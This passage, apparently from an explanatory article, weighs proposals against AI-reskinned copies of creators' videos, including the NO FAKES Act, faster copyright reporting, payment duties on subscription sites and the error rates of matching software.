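The American Civil Liberties Union and NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, oppose the bill. Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* reports their warning of a "heckler's veto", meaning that someone who dislikes a video could get it removed just by complaining. Penalties could reach $750,000, and NetChoice's Amy Bos argued that this gives platforms a "dangerous financial incentive" to remove lawful videos. A platform could lose far more by wrongly leaving up a replica than by wrongly removing a parody.

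The bill's sponsors say they have addressed many of these objections. Rep. Salazar's office says the 2026 version adds safeguards for free speech and exemptions for libraries, archives and research institutions. Earlier versions already had exceptions for news, satire and parody. But platforms decide whether to remove material within a day or two, while judges apply the exceptions months or years later. A comedian's impression of a politician could be removed just before an election and ruled lawful only after the vote.

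A new right could also hurt Hanas, whose own video is a riff on *The Bachelor*. Much of TikTok consists of people repeating each other's dances, jokes and poses. If the right covered movements and mannerisms broadly enough to apply to Gracie with no other evidence, it could also apply to a teenager doing somebody else's dance. Copyright avoids some of this problem because infringement depends on whether the copier took the recording, which is the better test in a reskinning case.

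The two sides disagree more directly about anonymity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the 2025 version partly because a rights holder could get a subpoena from a court clerk to identify an anonymous user before a judge had reviewed the claim. Hanas would presumably consider this the bill's best provision, but a stalker might also use it by pretending to be a wronged performer. Copyright law already allows subpoenas of this kind, so the bill would mainly extend an existing risk to more people.

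Some legal scholars worry that a new right could end up belonging to someone other than the person it is meant to protect. Jennifer Rothman of the University of Pennsylvania has argued for years that if people can transfer the rights to their own identities, they can lose them to record labels, managers or even creditors. The NO FAKES Act would limit this by requiring a living person's licence to be in writing, describe the intended uses and last no more than ten years. But ten years from the age of 24 is a large part of a musician's early career, and a young player may not feel able to refuse a clause in a standard contract.

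Bosher's unwaivable right is a stronger answer, but it could make some deals that performers want harder to reach. Digiday describes a $975 million agreement in which Khaby Lame, one of TikTok's biggest stars, licensed his AI double to Rich Sparkle Holdings. The company's share price has since fallen by more than 90 per cent, and Lame has said little about it. With 162 million followers, Lame can at least hire good lawyers before signing a deal, which less famous performers may not be able to do.

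### A faster way to report a copy

Aman wants a quicker copyright process, which would be a smaller change than creating a new right. She didn't say how it would work, but the 48-hour deadline for removing intimate images is an obvious model.

A two-day deadline alone might change very little, since Meta says it usually acts on a valid copyright report in less time than that. Most of Paige Davis's delay, as she described it to LBC, came before she sent a valid report.

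The improvement would therefore have to come at the start of the reporting process. If Instagram's ordinary reporting menu had included the question "Is this your video with someone else in it?" and sent reports from anyone who answered yes to the copyright team, Hanas might have got the three variants removed without her followers' help. That assumes her complaints went to the wrong place, which is likely but unconfirmed.

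Making copies easier to report also makes false claims easier, because the identity check and formal declaration that annoyed Davis hinder dishonest people too. Instagram could do the full check once for each original video, then let the creator report later copies in a few seconds. This would have helped Hanas, since every copy came from the same clip.

### Duties on the subscription sites

OnlyFans could in principle cut off the Gracie account's income, but its AI rules, like Fanvue's, cover only what happens on its own site. A new duty could require both sites to check how outside accounts advertise the pages they link to. The idea doesn't seem to have a prominent sponsor, and the people arguing about likeness rights have mostly ignored it.

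OnlyFans could act against copied videos without new detection software. Each seller would list the social media accounts that promote her page. If a creator complained that one of those accounts was using her videos, the site would ask the seller to show that she owned them or had permission to use them, and would hold back payments until she answered. Hanas wouldn't have to find every copy or learn the operator's name, because one good complaint could threaten the income from the whole account.

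The subscription sites can't easily argue that they have no responsibility for marketing on Instagram. Fanvue has published tutorials on promoting AI porn accounts there, according to a CNN investigation of fake late-night talk shows carried in HeadTopics' *AI-generated fake late-night videos flood Instagram search results*. Meta removed the accounts CNN had flagged, but didn't directly answer when asked whether their links to adult sites broke its policies. Instagram can also be careless about such links. When Garbage Day looked at Tiffany Sloane's profile, all her posts were gone, but the link to her OnlyFans page was still there.

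Bosher quotes the law professor Clare McGlynn, who said payment providers would find it difficult to keep supporting the business if creating pornographic deepfakes were illegal. Reskinning someone's video without permission is generally unlawful already, so a payment company that knows about it has a reason to act now.

The risk is sabotage, because anyone can link to a rival's OnlyFans page from an account full of stolen videos and then complain about it. Adult performers already lose Instagram accounts over dubious reports, and this kind of sabotage would put their income at risk as well. A site would need to let the seller disown the account before freezing anything. Any performer could do that easily, but a dishonest one would then have to explain why most of her customers kept arriving from that account. The site can often see where customers come from in its own traffic data.

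This is probably the most useful proposal for Hanas. It would have given the operator a reason not to make a fourth copy, though it wouldn't have stopped the first.

### Errors and returning operators

Much of the disagreement is about how often matching software makes mistakes, and nobody has published those numbers. Supporters of automatic removal assume the error rate is low, and critics assume it is high. Even for AI labelling, Instagram admits only that its systems "may not always get this right", according to *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026).

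Small differences in the rate of false alarms would matter a lot. Suppose 1,000 of every 10 million uploads are reskinned copies and the software finds 900 of them. If it also wrongly flags one ordinary video in 1,000, it produces about 10,000 false alarms, so eleven out of twelve flags are wrong and the critics have a strong case. If it wrongly flags only one in 100,000, it produces about 100 false alarms, so nine out of ten flags are right and the critics' case is fairly weak.

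The harm from a false match also depends on who checks it. Instagram's tool sends matches to the creator, who can dismiss a false one in a minute if she is honest and careful. If a law pushed platforms to remove matches automatically, a false match would get someone else's video removed.

It is also unclear whether a removal will last. Louder says the people behind a closed account can launch another, and the software makes that easier. According to Garbage Day, the AI video company Higgsfield advertised that its model could help customers make viral copies of Tiffany Sloane. Even a well-funded victim can face too many fakes to remove. UA.News reports that a company working with Paris Hilton identified more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her and helped remove more than 60,000.

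Opening an account is much easier than getting 90,000 people to follow it, and the operators behind Tiffany Sloane and Emily Hart both had failures as well as successes. If most operators need months to recover, closing an account is a serious penalty and Instagram should do it far more readily. It would be better to target their income if they can rebuild in a week. Someone could measure how long recovery takes by following a few hundred closed accounts and looking for the same faces, stolen videos and payment links elsewhere. Meta has the data to do this but hasn't published such a study.
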